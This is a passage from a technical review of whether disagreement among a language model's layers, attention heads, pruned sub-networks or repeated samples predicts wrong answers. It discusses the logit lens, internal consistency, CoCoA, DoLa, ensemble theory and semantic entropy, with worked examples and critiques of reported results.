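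The way researchers mark answers can strengthen this effect. Ostmeier and colleagues mainly required an exact match with the reference, so a correct answer with extra words could count as wrong. Their HotpotQA prompt asked for one to five words, but the Llama models' answers averaged 48 tokens, so a probe could score well there partly by recognising wordy answers. Van Dijk's marking for TriviaQA accepts any answer that contains the reference, which if anything favours long answers, but longer answers were still more often wrong.

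Van Dijk's probe scored well above the 0.64 achieved using length alone, so length is unlikely to explain all of its success. The gap between the two scores doesn't tell us how much of the probe's signal is independent of length, but testing the probe on right and wrong answers of equal length would show this.

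## Does disagreement between layers predict errors?

Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, while layers run in sequence, each using the output of the previous one. Researchers can read a provisional answer from the residual stream after each layer and count how many match the model's final answer. Few matches might mean that the model nearly gave a different answer, or only that later layers improved on a poor early one.

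### Reading a provisional answer from a middle layer

The usual tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. If h_ℓ is the vector at the last token after layer ℓ, the lens gives the next-token probabilities

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

W_U contains the learned vector u_y for each token y in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. The most probable token is the layer's provisional answer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", this answer might be an unrelated word at layer 5, "Rome" at layer 15 and "Italy" from layer 20 onwards.

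*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, cautions that the lens shows what information a layer's vector contains, not what the model uses. Later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token and may rely on information that never ranks highly.

The lens is least reliable in early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the top-ranked tokens as hard to trust. Late layers can also mislead. In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of over 90 percent on one logic task, whatever the question. Whether such a layer agrees with the model's answer depends on which answer the model gave, not on whether it was right.

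To correct this, Xie and colleagues found the median probability of "True" at each layer and counted only questions at or above it as "True". This works when about half the statements are true, which can't be assumed when monitoring a model in ordinary use.

Another remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a learned linear transformation for each layer. Researchers train each transformation to bring its layer's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that this training can hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output. A tuned lens may therefore understate how much the layers disagree.

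### Counting the layers that agree

Xie and colleagues define internal consistency as the share of earlier layers whose provisional answer matches the final one. For a model with L layers, it is

IC = (1/(L − 1)) Σ_{ℓ<L} 1[ŷ_ℓ = ŷ_L]

where ŷ_ℓ is the provisional answer at layer ℓ, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a nine-layer model answers "True" after its first eight layers gave F, T, F, F, T, T, T and T. Five of the eight match, so its internal consistency is 0.625.

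In one example, Mistral-7B had to decide whether a statement followed from a list of facts about invented creatures. A sound chain of reasoning led to the right answer with an internal consistency of 0.875. Another chain included a step that was not in the list and led to the wrong answer with an internal consistency of 0.656.

Xie and colleagues used the score to choose an answer from 40 sampled chains of reasoning for each question. Plain self-consistency picks the most common answer, while their method adds up the internal consistency scores of the chains that reach each answer and picks the one with the highest total. If three chains end in "True" with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and two end in "False" with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, the method picks "False", by 1.7 to 1.4.

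They tested four models on four sets of true-or-false questions. BoolQ questions are about a passage, CoinFlip questions require tracking a coin through a series of flips, and PrOntoQA and ProofWriter questions require three-step deductions. The table shows average accuracy in percent across the four sets, after an adjustment that makes half of each model's answers "True". The probability-gap method uses the difference in output probability between the two leading answer tokens.

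| Model | Single answer | Most common answer | Probability gap | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

Internal consistency beat a single answer by 1.8 to 4.9 points, but on average almost two thirds of that gain came from sampling 40 answers. It beat the most common answer by 0.6 to 1.7 points and the probability gap by only 0.2 to 1.2. When Xie and colleagues had the models break each question into simpler ones, the probability gap did slightly better than internal consistency in three of the four models. Agreement between layers carries information about correctness, but most of that information is already available in the output.

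Some layers matter more than others. Learning a weight for each layer from 500 questions per dataset added another 0.5 to 1.4 points, and weights learned on PrOntoQA worked almost equally well on the other three datasets.

Xie and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning lowered internal consistency even though it improved accuracy. A consistency threshold set on direct answers could therefore flag too many correct answers as errors when the model reasons step by step.

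### Do wrong answers settle later?

Internal consistency depends heavily on when an answer settles. In a model with L layers, if the final answer first becomes the leading answer at layer d and remains so in every later layer, internal consistency is (L − d)/(L − 1). In a 32-layer model, it is 0.39 for an answer that settles at layer 20 and 0.29 for one that settles at layer 23.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested whether wrong answers emerge at later layers than right ones. They used the tuned lens on five models and 11 collections of multiple-choice questions. The probability of the final answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, although it stayed somewhat lower afterwards for wrong answers.

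They also calculated 85 correlations between being wrong and settling late, one for each model and question set. In their table of results, 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3 and the highest is 0.48. In the text, they instead report that 97 percent are positive and 80 percent are below 0.3. If half the answers are wrong and settling depths are normally distributed with equal spread, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. Wrong answers tend to settle later, but a monitor that used only this signal would make many mistakes. The tuned lens may also have hidden some of the difference.

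Models that write out long chains of reasoning show the opposite pattern. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared each layer's provisional probabilities with the final ones and counted a token as late-settling if the two became similar only in the last 15 percent of layers. They tested eight model settings on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. Responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often right in 30 of the 32 combinations, with an average correlation of 0.69.

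That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that the measure can identify wrong responses. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups by their share of late-settling tokens and correlated that share with each group's accuracy. If the shares rose in even steps and the groups were 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 percent accurate, the correlation would be 1, but the measure would barely help identify a wrong response.

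The share of late-settling tokens also depends on wording. Words such as "and" and "is" often settle early, while results after an equals sign settle late, so a concise calculation may have a higher share than a rambling one. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds late-settling tokens too common to be informative on their own. A rule that treats late settling as a sign of error could easily rate a reasoning model's correct answers as more suspect than its wrong ones.

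### Changing the answer when layers disagree

To improve answers, DoLa (Chuang et al., 2023) favours tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is", and between those layers the probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.40 to 0.45 while that of "Canberra" rises from 0.05 to 0.35. Ordinary decoding picks "Sydney", but DoLa favours "Canberra" because its probability has grown sevenfold.

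Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. Their method, CoCoA, treats change in the middle third of the layers as a sign that the model has failed to recall a fact. Where two or more next tokens are plausible, CoCoA continues the text from each of them to produce several candidate spans. For each span S, it averages the residual-stream vectors over the span's tokens to get one vector H_j per layer. The disagreement score is the cosine distance between neighbouring layers, added up over the N middle layers from m to n and divided by N:

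M(S) = (1/N) Σ_{j=m}^{n−1} (1 − cos(H_j, H_{j+1}))

A second version compares each middle layer with the final layer instead. The basic method picks the span with the highest log p_S − αM(S), where p_S is the span's probability and α sets the size of the penalty. The best-performing version uses log p_S × (1 + αM(S)), which penalises improbable spans more.

For example, if α is 1, a span with a log probability of −1.0 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores −1.5, while one with a log probability of −1.2 and a disagreement of 0.1 scores −1.32. CoCoA picks the second span, although the first is more probable.

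Subbalakshmi and colleagues tested CoCoA on TruthfulQA and scored it by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. With Llama-3-8B, the score rose from 37.81 under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, to 50.20 under CoCoA. CoCoA beat DeCoRe, the strongest competing method, by only 1.57 points.

Part of the larger gain, 12.39 points, did not come from measuring disagreement. With α set to zero, CoCoA compares whole spans but ignores the layers. This version scored 42.24, a gain of 4.43 points. The disagreement penalty added the other 7.96, more by making answers informative (from 55.4 to 62.8 percent) than by making them truthful (from 76.3 to 80.0 percent).

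The benefit also varied between models. Mistral-7B gained 3.5 points, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.2 with the version that uses the final layer. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B did slightly worse than with greedy decoding. The choice of layers mattered too, since Llama-3-8B scored 42.8 with a penalty based on all its layers, barely more than with no penalty.

In the same tests, DoLa raised Llama-3-8B's score by 6.3 points but lowered the other four models' scores by 1 to 18 points. With Qwen2.5-14B, it made answers more truthful mainly by raising the share of "I have no comment" replies from 22.5 to 54.5 percent. Both methods helped Llama, although one rewards change between layers and the other penalises it. These results don't conflict, because the methods measure different things at different depths, but they also don't show that change between layers is good or bad in general.

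CoCoA also does little about confident errors. It acts only where several tokens are plausible, and its penalty shrinks as a span becomes more probable. For a span with a probability of 0.98, a disagreement of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.01.

### Detectors trained on changes between layers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, train a small neural network on how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. They measure whether each layer moves a token's vector towards the tokens that the layer's heads attend to. To do this, they project the layer's update onto the vector of every token in the context and use softmax to turn the results into a distribution. Then they calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this distribution and the heads' average attention. A low value suggests that attention drives the update, and a high value suggests that the MLP does. The network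 takes as input one such score per layer, averaged over the answer.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.84 for three instruction-tuned models on four datasets. It averaged 0.79, compared with 0.76 for SAPLMA, an earlier probe that reads the residual stream directly. On datasets it was not trained on, its AUROC fell by 8.6 percent on average, compared with 10.2 percent for SAPLMA.

The ICR score compares two quantities within one layer, so it doesn't measure disagreement between layers. A model could have the same provisional answer at every layer and still get high ICR scores. The score doesn't measure disagreement between heads either, because it averages their attention. Replacing that attention with a uniform distribution lowered Gemma-2's average AUROC only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.78, so most of the signal came from the updates.

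PoP, a detector that Badu (2026) describes in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, calculates the cosine distance between the vectors of neighbouring layers for each token, much as CoCoA does for spans. A trained network combines these distances with a summary of the vectors and the changes in that summary from token to token. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, PoP reached an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.701 using only the distances between layers and 0.672 using only the static vectors.

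The gap between those last two figures is small for the amount of data. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and Badu kept 15 percent for testing. With one answer per question, that leaves about 123 test answers, and an AUROC near 0.70 has a standard error of almost 0.05. The training set would have about 570 answers, while the scoring network has up to 1.4 million trainable parameters.

Two other results suggest that comparing layers adds little. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that averaging probes from several layers improved on the best single layer in all nine conditions tested, but by at most 0.0086 AUROC. *TriLens* (2026) uses the logit lens to measure uncertainty, as entropy, in the attention block, the MLP and the residual stream at each layer. These entropies captured much of the useful signal in DoLa-style contrasts between layers, and adding a term for disagreement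 within each layer made little difference.

When a model has low confidence at every layer, its provisional answer will often change from one layer to the next, so disagreement between layers can predict errors simply because it accompanies uncertainty. The final layer may show that uncertainty best. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) finds that confidence at intermediate layers predicts correctness, but that right and wrong answers differ most clearly at the final layer.

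### Is a late change an error or a correction?

The main objection to treating layer disagreement as a sign of error is that each layer is supposed to change the residual stream. In the Dallas example, a logit lens might show "Texas" at a middle layer, which would count as disagreement even though the model goes on to give the right answer, "Austin". Copy suppression in GPT-2 small also makes a useful late change, lowering the score of "love" so that the model predicts "war".

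But late changes can also cause errors. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested whether models can count repeated tokens. A linear probe could recover the correct count from every layer, even when the model gave the wrong number. In the models that failed, the wrong answer became stable 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the incorrect "8" first appeared at layer 22 and became stable at layer 24. In the larger Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer emerged and no later layer overrode it.

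One way to refine the measure is to distinguish steady changes from reversals. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between successive layer-to-layer changes in the next-token probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are "Rome" and "Italy". If the probability of "Rome" goes from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.3, both changes are in the same direction and the similarity is 1. If it goes from 0.8 to 0.3 and back to 0.6, the similarity is −1. The method treats strongly negative values as a sign of hallucination.

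This would not flag a model that moves steadily from "Rome" to "Italy", but it would still flag a late correction. When early layers build up support for "love" and a later head reduces it, the probabilities also reverse. To tell a correction from a corruption, we need to know which answer is better, and we can't infer that from the size and direction of the change.

### When the right answer is present but unused

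Agreement between layers can also mislead because it reflects only the top-ranked answer at each depth. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that set one label to "apple" and, after a long stretch of filler, another to "banana". After more filler, they then asked for the value of the first label. The filler contained many decoy words.

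With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 20 percent of the time. Karim and colleagues took the errors in which the model named a wrong word from about 50 possible values, and trained a linear probe to recover the correct one. The probe succeeded on 74 percent of these errors from the final layer, compared with about 2 percent by chance. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe succeeded on 39 percent.

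Perfect agreement between layers would show only that the same answer ranked first at each layer. Even if every layer's provisional answer were "banana", the residual stream could still contain "apple" in a form that the model's scoring step does not rank first.

The middle layers might not reveal the conflict either. Halfway through the network, the probe recovered the correct value on only 8 percent of the errors with 256 tokens of filler. If a probe trained to find the correct value rarely finds "apple" there, the logit lens is unlikely to show it as the provisional answer. Comparing the layers would then not show that the model had the right value and failed to use it.

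On other tasks, however, the middle layers can predict the right answer better than the later ones, as Xie and colleagues found when they trained probes on Llama-2-7B's reasoning in PrOntoQA. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also finds that a model can fail to choose an answer that was readable in its middle layers. In these cases, comparing the middle and final layers is more likely to expose the error.

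Such probes don't establish that the scoring step loses the right answer, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) show in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose option A always scores 0, while option B scores −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always picks A, so it is wrong whenever B is right. A probe on the final layer may identify every one of these errors, but B's score also reveals which option is right, so the scoring step hasn't lost that information.

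They tested this on Pythia-1.4B with a task similar to Karim and colleagues'. They trained one classifier on the final residual stream and another on the model's scores for the 25 possible answers. On 193 errors, the residual stream classifier found the right answer 14 percent of the time and the score classifier 18 percent. A statistical comparison detected no advantage for the residual stream, but the classifiers had only 20 training examples per answer, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Still, anyone building a monitor that reads hidden layers should first check whether the full set of output scores works as well.

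A monitor would need more than the top two scores, because the right answer came second in only 43 of the 193 errors. In the other 150, it would be comparing two wrong answers.

### Layers compared with heads

Researchers have tested disagreement between layers more directly than disagreement between heads. Internal consistency is a single score that needs no labelled errors, and Xie and colleagues decided in advance that low values should count against an answer. Neither of the two main studies of head disagreement reports such a test. The relationship between disagreement and error also has a more consistent direction for layers, at least when the model gives a short answer to a closed question. Wrong answers settled at later layers than correct ones in nearly all of Kim, Yoo and Oh's comparisons, whereas the direction for heads changed between images and text.

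PoP makes a rare comparison of layer distances and attention features on the same data. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, the distances between layers had an AUROC of 0.701, while a version that used only attention had 0.592. But attention features don't necessarily measure disagreement between heads, and van Dijk's probe of how focused each head is reached about 0.9 on TruthfulQA with other models. The low score may reflect Badu's choice of features rather than a weakness of attention in general.

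The evidence that disagreement predicts confident errors is stronger for heads than for layers. Switching off random heads caught more of Qwen3-4B's confident errors on BabiQA than output entropy did. The studies of internal consistency and CoCoA report no comparable result for layers.

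## Can the parts of one model serve as an ensemble?

An ensemble is a group of models that each answer the same question. Disagreement among them is a well-established sign of uncertainty, which is one reason to expect that disagreement among attention heads or layers is too. But heads and layers differ from the members of an ensemble in ways that weaken the comparison.

### Why separately trained models disagree

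A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks, often five, that have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The networks usually agree where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere, each network's answer depends partly on its starting weights. For example, many different curves pass through the same four points, so networks that fit all four will agree near the points but may differ widely between them.

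A fifth point would rule out some of those curves, so the disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce. Uncertainty from chance or ambiguity need not make networks disagree. For example, well-trained networks should all give a fair coin a 50 percent probability of landing heads, even though nobody can predict the result.

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) measures epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement between ensemble members' answer probabilities, using D, the same measure applied earlier to heads' attention weights.

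A five-member ensemble needs five training runs and about five times the computation for each answer. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this afterward. It runs the network several times on the same input and measures how much the predictions vary. Kim and colleagues' method is similar but randomly switches off attention heads. The runs share nearly all their weights, so their predictions are less independent than those of separately trained networks.

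Even a deep ensemble misses some errors. Its members all learn from the same data, so a common misconception in the data can lead them all to the same wrong answer.

### How disagreement relates to error

For numerical predictions, an exact formula links an ensemble's disagreement to its error. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression*, derive it and credit Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994. If member i predicts f_i and has weight w_i, with weights that add up to 1, the ensemble predicts f̄ = Σ_i w_i f_i. When the true value is y,

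(y − f̄)² = Σ_i w_i (y − f_i)² − Σ_i w_i (f_i − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the average squared difference between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. This result, called the ambiguity decomposition, follows from writing each member's error as (y − f̄) − (f_i − f̄), where y is the target, f_i is the member's prediction and f̄ is the average prediction. When this error is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term disappears because the members' deviations from their average sum to zero.

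Suppose three members with equal weights predict 4, 6 and 8. The ensemble predicts 6, and the disagreement is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. If the truth is 6, the members' average squared error is also 2.67, so the ensemble's squared error is 0. If the truth is 9, the average is 11.67 and the ensemble's squared error is 9. The disagreement is the same in both cases, so disagreement alone can't determine the ensemble's error.

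The minus sign in the formula means that, for a given average error, members that disagree more make a better ensemble. Disagreement can still be a warning, because members that give different answers can't all be right, and their average squared error is always at least as large as their disagreement. Even when some members are wrong, though, the ensemble as a whole may be right.

How well disagreement predicts the ensemble's error depends on how much of the error the members share. Suppose each prediction equals the truth plus a shared error b and an independent random error with variance s². With M members, the expected disagreement is s²(M − 1)/M, and the ensemble's expected squared error is b² + s²/M. If M is 3 and s² is 4, the expected disagreement is 2.67 for any b, but the expected squared error is 1.33 if b is 0 and 10.33 if b is 3.

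### Do heads and layers qualify as members?

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can indicate error only if each member performs the whole task and the members don't share most of their errors. Attention heads don't meet the first condition, because training gives them different functions and the model adds their outputs together instead of choosing among complete answers.

The model adds its heads' contributions together rather than averaging them as competing estimates. The contributions can vary a lot or a little and still add up to the same output, as in the earlier comparison of strong conflict with weak agreement. The ambiguity decomposition gives no information about the error here, because no head's contribution is a prediction of the total.

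Layers come closer to being an ensemble than heads do, since the logit lens can turn each layer's residual stream into a provisional answer. But standard training optimizes only the final output, so an early layer need not produce an answer to the task. The answers also share errors, since each layer builds on the earlier ones and a mistake at layer 5 can affect every later answer.

Researchers have tried to meet these conditions by using copies of the whole network, each with some of its heads removed, as the members of the ensemble. Unlike a single head, each copy can answer a question.

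### Ensembles of pruned heads

In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) build an ensemble from one trained transformer. They make three copies, remove different heads from each, and usually train them further. Then they merge the copies into one network, called a Hydra Ensemble, which keeps the three sets of heads separate but averages the MLP weights. A single run produces three predictions and takes about 1.07 times as long as a run of the original image model, while a deep ensemble of three takes almost three times as long.

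The table shows how well each method distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from inputs like its training data. The AUROC here is the chance that the method rates an unfamiliar input as more suspect than a familiar one. ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100 are collections of labelled images, and SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews.

| Method | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.844 | 0.855 | 0.702 |
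| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.837 | 0.847 | 0.722 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.855 | 0.861 | 0.748 |
| One pruned network | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.750 |
| Hydra Ensemble | 0.863 | 0.894 | 0.776 |

The Hydra Ensemble beat the deep ensemble on all three, but a single pruned network came close to the Hydra Ensemble and slightly beat it on CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement over the original network therefore came from choosing which heads to keep, not from combining three members. Gabetni and colleagues chose the heads using extra data designed to test uncertainty. The deep ensemble for SST-2 was also a weak competitor, because its three members shared one language model and differed only in their final classifiers. On the image sets, where its members were fully separate, the deep ensemble was 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the Hydra Ensemble on familiar images.

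These tests measure whether a model can detect unfamiliar inputs. This differs from whether it can rank its correct answers above its incorrect ones, since a model can get a familiar kind of question wrong and an unfamiliar one right.

Another experiment shows that heads are far from interchangeable. Gabetni and colleagues removed about two of the 12 heads per layer from a model that matches images with captions, without further training. Average accuracy over nine datasets fell from 73.7 to 60.8 percent when they chose the heads by a standard estimate of importance, but only to 71.9 percent when they used the uncertainty data. Removing any sixth of a deep ensemble's members would normally reduce its accuracy only slightly.

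### An output after every layer

Layers can attempt the whole task if researchers train them to. In *Layer Ensembles*, Kushibar, Campello and colleagues (2022) added ten output modules at different depths of a network that outlines structures in medical images. The network is convolutional, so it has no transformer-style attention heads. For each image, the researchers measured how much the outlines from neighbouring modules overlapped and combined these overlaps into one agreement score.

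Agreement between layers predicted the quality of the final outline well, with a rank correlation of 0.785 for breast masses in mammograms and 0.649 for heart structures in MRI scans. On the breast images, the variance of a five-network deep ensemble had an equally strong correlation of −0.785, which is negative because high variance indicates a poor outline. On the heart images, the best deep-ensemble measure reached −0.433. Kushibar and colleagues ignored the first three outputs for breast images and the first five for heart images because this gave the best correlations, so the results may overstate how well their method works.

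Liu and colleagues go further and train each layer separately, with its own target and no error signal from later layers. Their networks predict numbers. Early layers learn to place the answer in one of a few wide ranges, and later layers use narrower ranges. The final prediction is the average of the layers' estimates, and the variance of those estimates is the uncertainty score.

On four artificial tasks, this variance had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with the size of the error, ranging from 0.29 to 0.83 depending on the task. Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs reached 0.33, and an ensemble of five snapshots (copies of one network saved during training) reached 0.30. Liu and colleagues did not report this comparison for their real-world datasets.

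The layers also made partly different errors. On the same tasks, their disagreement cancelled between 43 and 68 percent of their average squared error. But when the researchers averaged the layers of a conventionally trained network that also had a target for each layer, the typical error fell only on the two tasks with a single output. It rose on the two with several outputs, in one case from 0.019 to 0.039. The ambiguity decomposition guarantees that an ensemble does at least as well as its average member, but the ensemble can still do worse than its best member, which in a conventional network may be the final layer.

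A standard language model isn't given a training target for each layer, so the provisional answers read from its intermediate layers with the logit lens are less like ensemble members than the outputs in either study are.

### Disagreement among the values a head retrieves

It is also possible to treat the pieces of information that a head retrieves as the members. Chatzis and Papadoulas (2026), in *Lévy Attention*, study models that fill gaps in irregular records, such as a patient's heart rate over a day in hospital. To estimate a missing reading, a head attends to other readings and averages what it retrieves. Apart from a smoothing step, the method measures disagreement as

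S = Σ_i p_i ‖v_i‖² − ‖Σ_i p_i v_i‖²

where p_i is the weight on reading i and v_i is the vector the head retrieves from it. S is the weighted variance of the retrieved vectors.

If a head attends equally to values of 10 and 20, S is 25. If it attends equally to two values of 15, S is 0. In both cases, the average is 15 and the attention entropy is 0.693. Attention entropy measures how many values the head uses but not whether they conflict.

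Chatzis and Papadoulas hid 30 percent of the readings in two datasets and tested how well several signals ranked the models' errors. PhysioNet contains densely sampled hospital records, and USHCN contains sparser records from US climate stations. The ranking gap in the table measures how much more slowly the average error falls when the least trusted predictions are removed first than when the predictions with the largest errors are removed first. Lower is better, and a perfect ranking has a gap of 0. The second number in each cell is the rank correlation between the signal and the size of the error.

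| Signal | PhysioNet: gap / correlation | USHCN: gap / correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among retrieved values | 0.438 / 0.213 | 0.341 / 0.480 |
| Five-model ensemble | 0.461 / 0.225 | 0.302 / 0.568 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 runs | 0.482 / 0.182 | 0.560 / 0.294 |
| Variance predictor trained on labelled data | 0.441 / 0.216 | 0.191 / 0.660 |
| Attention entropy | 0.629 / 0.009 | not reported |

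Disagreement among the retrieved values takes only one run to measure, and it did about as well as a five-model ensemble on the hospital records and came fairly close on the climate records. Attention entropy was almost useless. Chatzis and Papadoulas measured it in a matching model with ordinary softmax attention, where the spread of the attended values still had a correlation of 0.138 and a gap of 0.471. The advantage of comparing values instead of weights therefore doesn't depend entirely on the new type of attention.

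The correlations on the hospital records are low for every signal. On the climate records, labelled data helped much more than extra models did. The method measures disagreement within each head and averages it over heads, so it does not test whether heads disagree with one another.

The approach may work because nearby readings are rough estimates of the missing one, but a language model's head often retrieves information of a different kind. A head that attends to both "country" and "Colosseum" may retrieve very different vectors because the task requires both pieces of information, not because they conflict.

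### A few different members or many similar ones?

Ensemble members that attempt the same task can still be too similar. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) added five prediction heads (small output modules, not attention heads) to RoBERTa, an older language model. Each one judged the same aspects of a restaurant review, such as food and service, and the system averaged their judgements to predict the review's overall sentiment.

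When the five modules had identical settings, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.087 with errors. When the modules differed in size, amount of dropout and how they summarised the text, the correlation rose to 0.287. Given the systems' error rates, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 and 0.68. An ensemble of five separately trained models reached a correlation of 0.189, or an AUROC of about 0.62, with about five times as many parameters.

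Adding modules helped less than making them more varied. Increasing the number of varied modules from five to 20 raised the AUROC only from about 0.68 to 0.70, while five varied modules beat five identical ones by a wide margin. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that five varied modules also beat 15 identical ones, but they report no test with 15 identical modules.

Their system also has a separate module that predicts how often human readers would be unable to judge an aspect of the review. This helps distinguish missing knowledge from ambiguity. When the prediction heads disagreed about a review that the module rated as clear, the system was right 56.6 percent of the time. It was right 85.7 percent of the time when the heads agreed about a review rated as ambiguous, so ambiguity alone was not a sign of error.

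Mukherjee and colleagues' prediction heads produce different outputs for the same task. Attention heads also differ from one another, but without a shared task, their differences may reflect only their different functions.

### How uncertainty can disappear inside a large model

Averaging can also hide disagreement, as Kirsch shows with ensembles of ensembles. If independent models' predictions have a variance of 4 and researchers divide the models into groups of 16, the variance between the groups' averages is only 0.25. As the groups get larger, this variance approaches zero, although the models within each group disagree as much as before. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

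Kirsch tested this by grouping 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and measuring how much the groups disagreed on pictures of house numbers. As the groups grew from one network to 12, they disagreed less, and their disagreement became a slightly worse way to identify the unfamiliar pictures.

A single large network may also act like an ensemble, because a wide layer adds up the outputs of many units, which may average out their differences. If so, several large models could agree on an unfamiliar question because each has already averaged away its internal disagreement. Kirsch calls this idea implicit ensembling. In groups of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less on both digits and unfamiliar images, with about the same accuracy. But wider networks were slightly better at identifying unfamiliar images,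 so disagreement did not necessarily become less informative as it shrank.

To look for the hidden disagreement, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network. Each used a different subset of the original weights, chosen to differ as much as possible from the others while still classifying digits well. The extracted networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. Some of this disagreement may come from the selection procedure, which rewarded differences between the subsets. The extracted ensemble was also worse at identifying unfamiliar images than the original network's output entropy.

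Kirsch found a simpler way to extract an ensemble from large image classifiers that average information from different regions of a picture before classifying it. Removing the averaging step yields a separate classification for each region, up to 49 in the ResNet models. In those models, rejecting pictures on which the regions' classifications disagreed generally left more accurate predictions than rejecting pictures with high output entropy. This advantage mostly disappeared after Kirsch rescaled the models' outputs to improve calibration.

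The regions can act as ensemble members because the same final classifier can turn each one into a complete answer. Researchers can similarly apply a language model's scoring step to a single attention head's output, but the model's training never required that output to be an answer on its own.

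## How does it compare with asking the model several times?

Asking a model the same question several times can also produce competing answers, because models usually pick tokens partly at random. Each sample is a complete answer to the question, unlike the output of an attention head. But the samples all come from the same weights, so they can share the same mistakes.

### Ten answers to one question

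*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) applied this idea to problems that take several steps. Its method samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the choice as

â = arg max_a Σ_k 1[a_k = a]

where a_k is the final answer of sample k. The share of samples that give the winning answer can serve as a measure of confidence. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), taking the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

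The right answer can be the most common one even if most samples are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30 percent and ten wrong answers have 7 percent each. With enough samples, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. But if a single wrong answer has a probability of 40 percent, more samples make that answer more likely to be the most common, and accuracy on that question falls from 30 percent towards zero.

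Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use to detect confabulations, looks at how widely the answers are spread. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that has to name the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it knows nothing. Suppose ten samples give these answers:

| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| "Portland" | 2 |
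| "Portland, Oregon" | 2 |
| "She was born in Portland." | 1 |
| "Denver" | 3 |
| "Boston" | 2 |

Self-consistency would return Portland with a confidence of 0.5. To compute semantic entropy, a researcher first groups the answers by meaning. A second language model usually does this by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. The ten samples form groups of five, three and two, so the entropy is

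−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and 2.30 if they all had different meanings. Treating the five wordings as five separate answers would give 1.56, because "Portland" and "Portland, Oregon" would count as a conflict. This simple version counts samples, while Farquhar and colleagues' main version also uses the probability that the model gave each sample.

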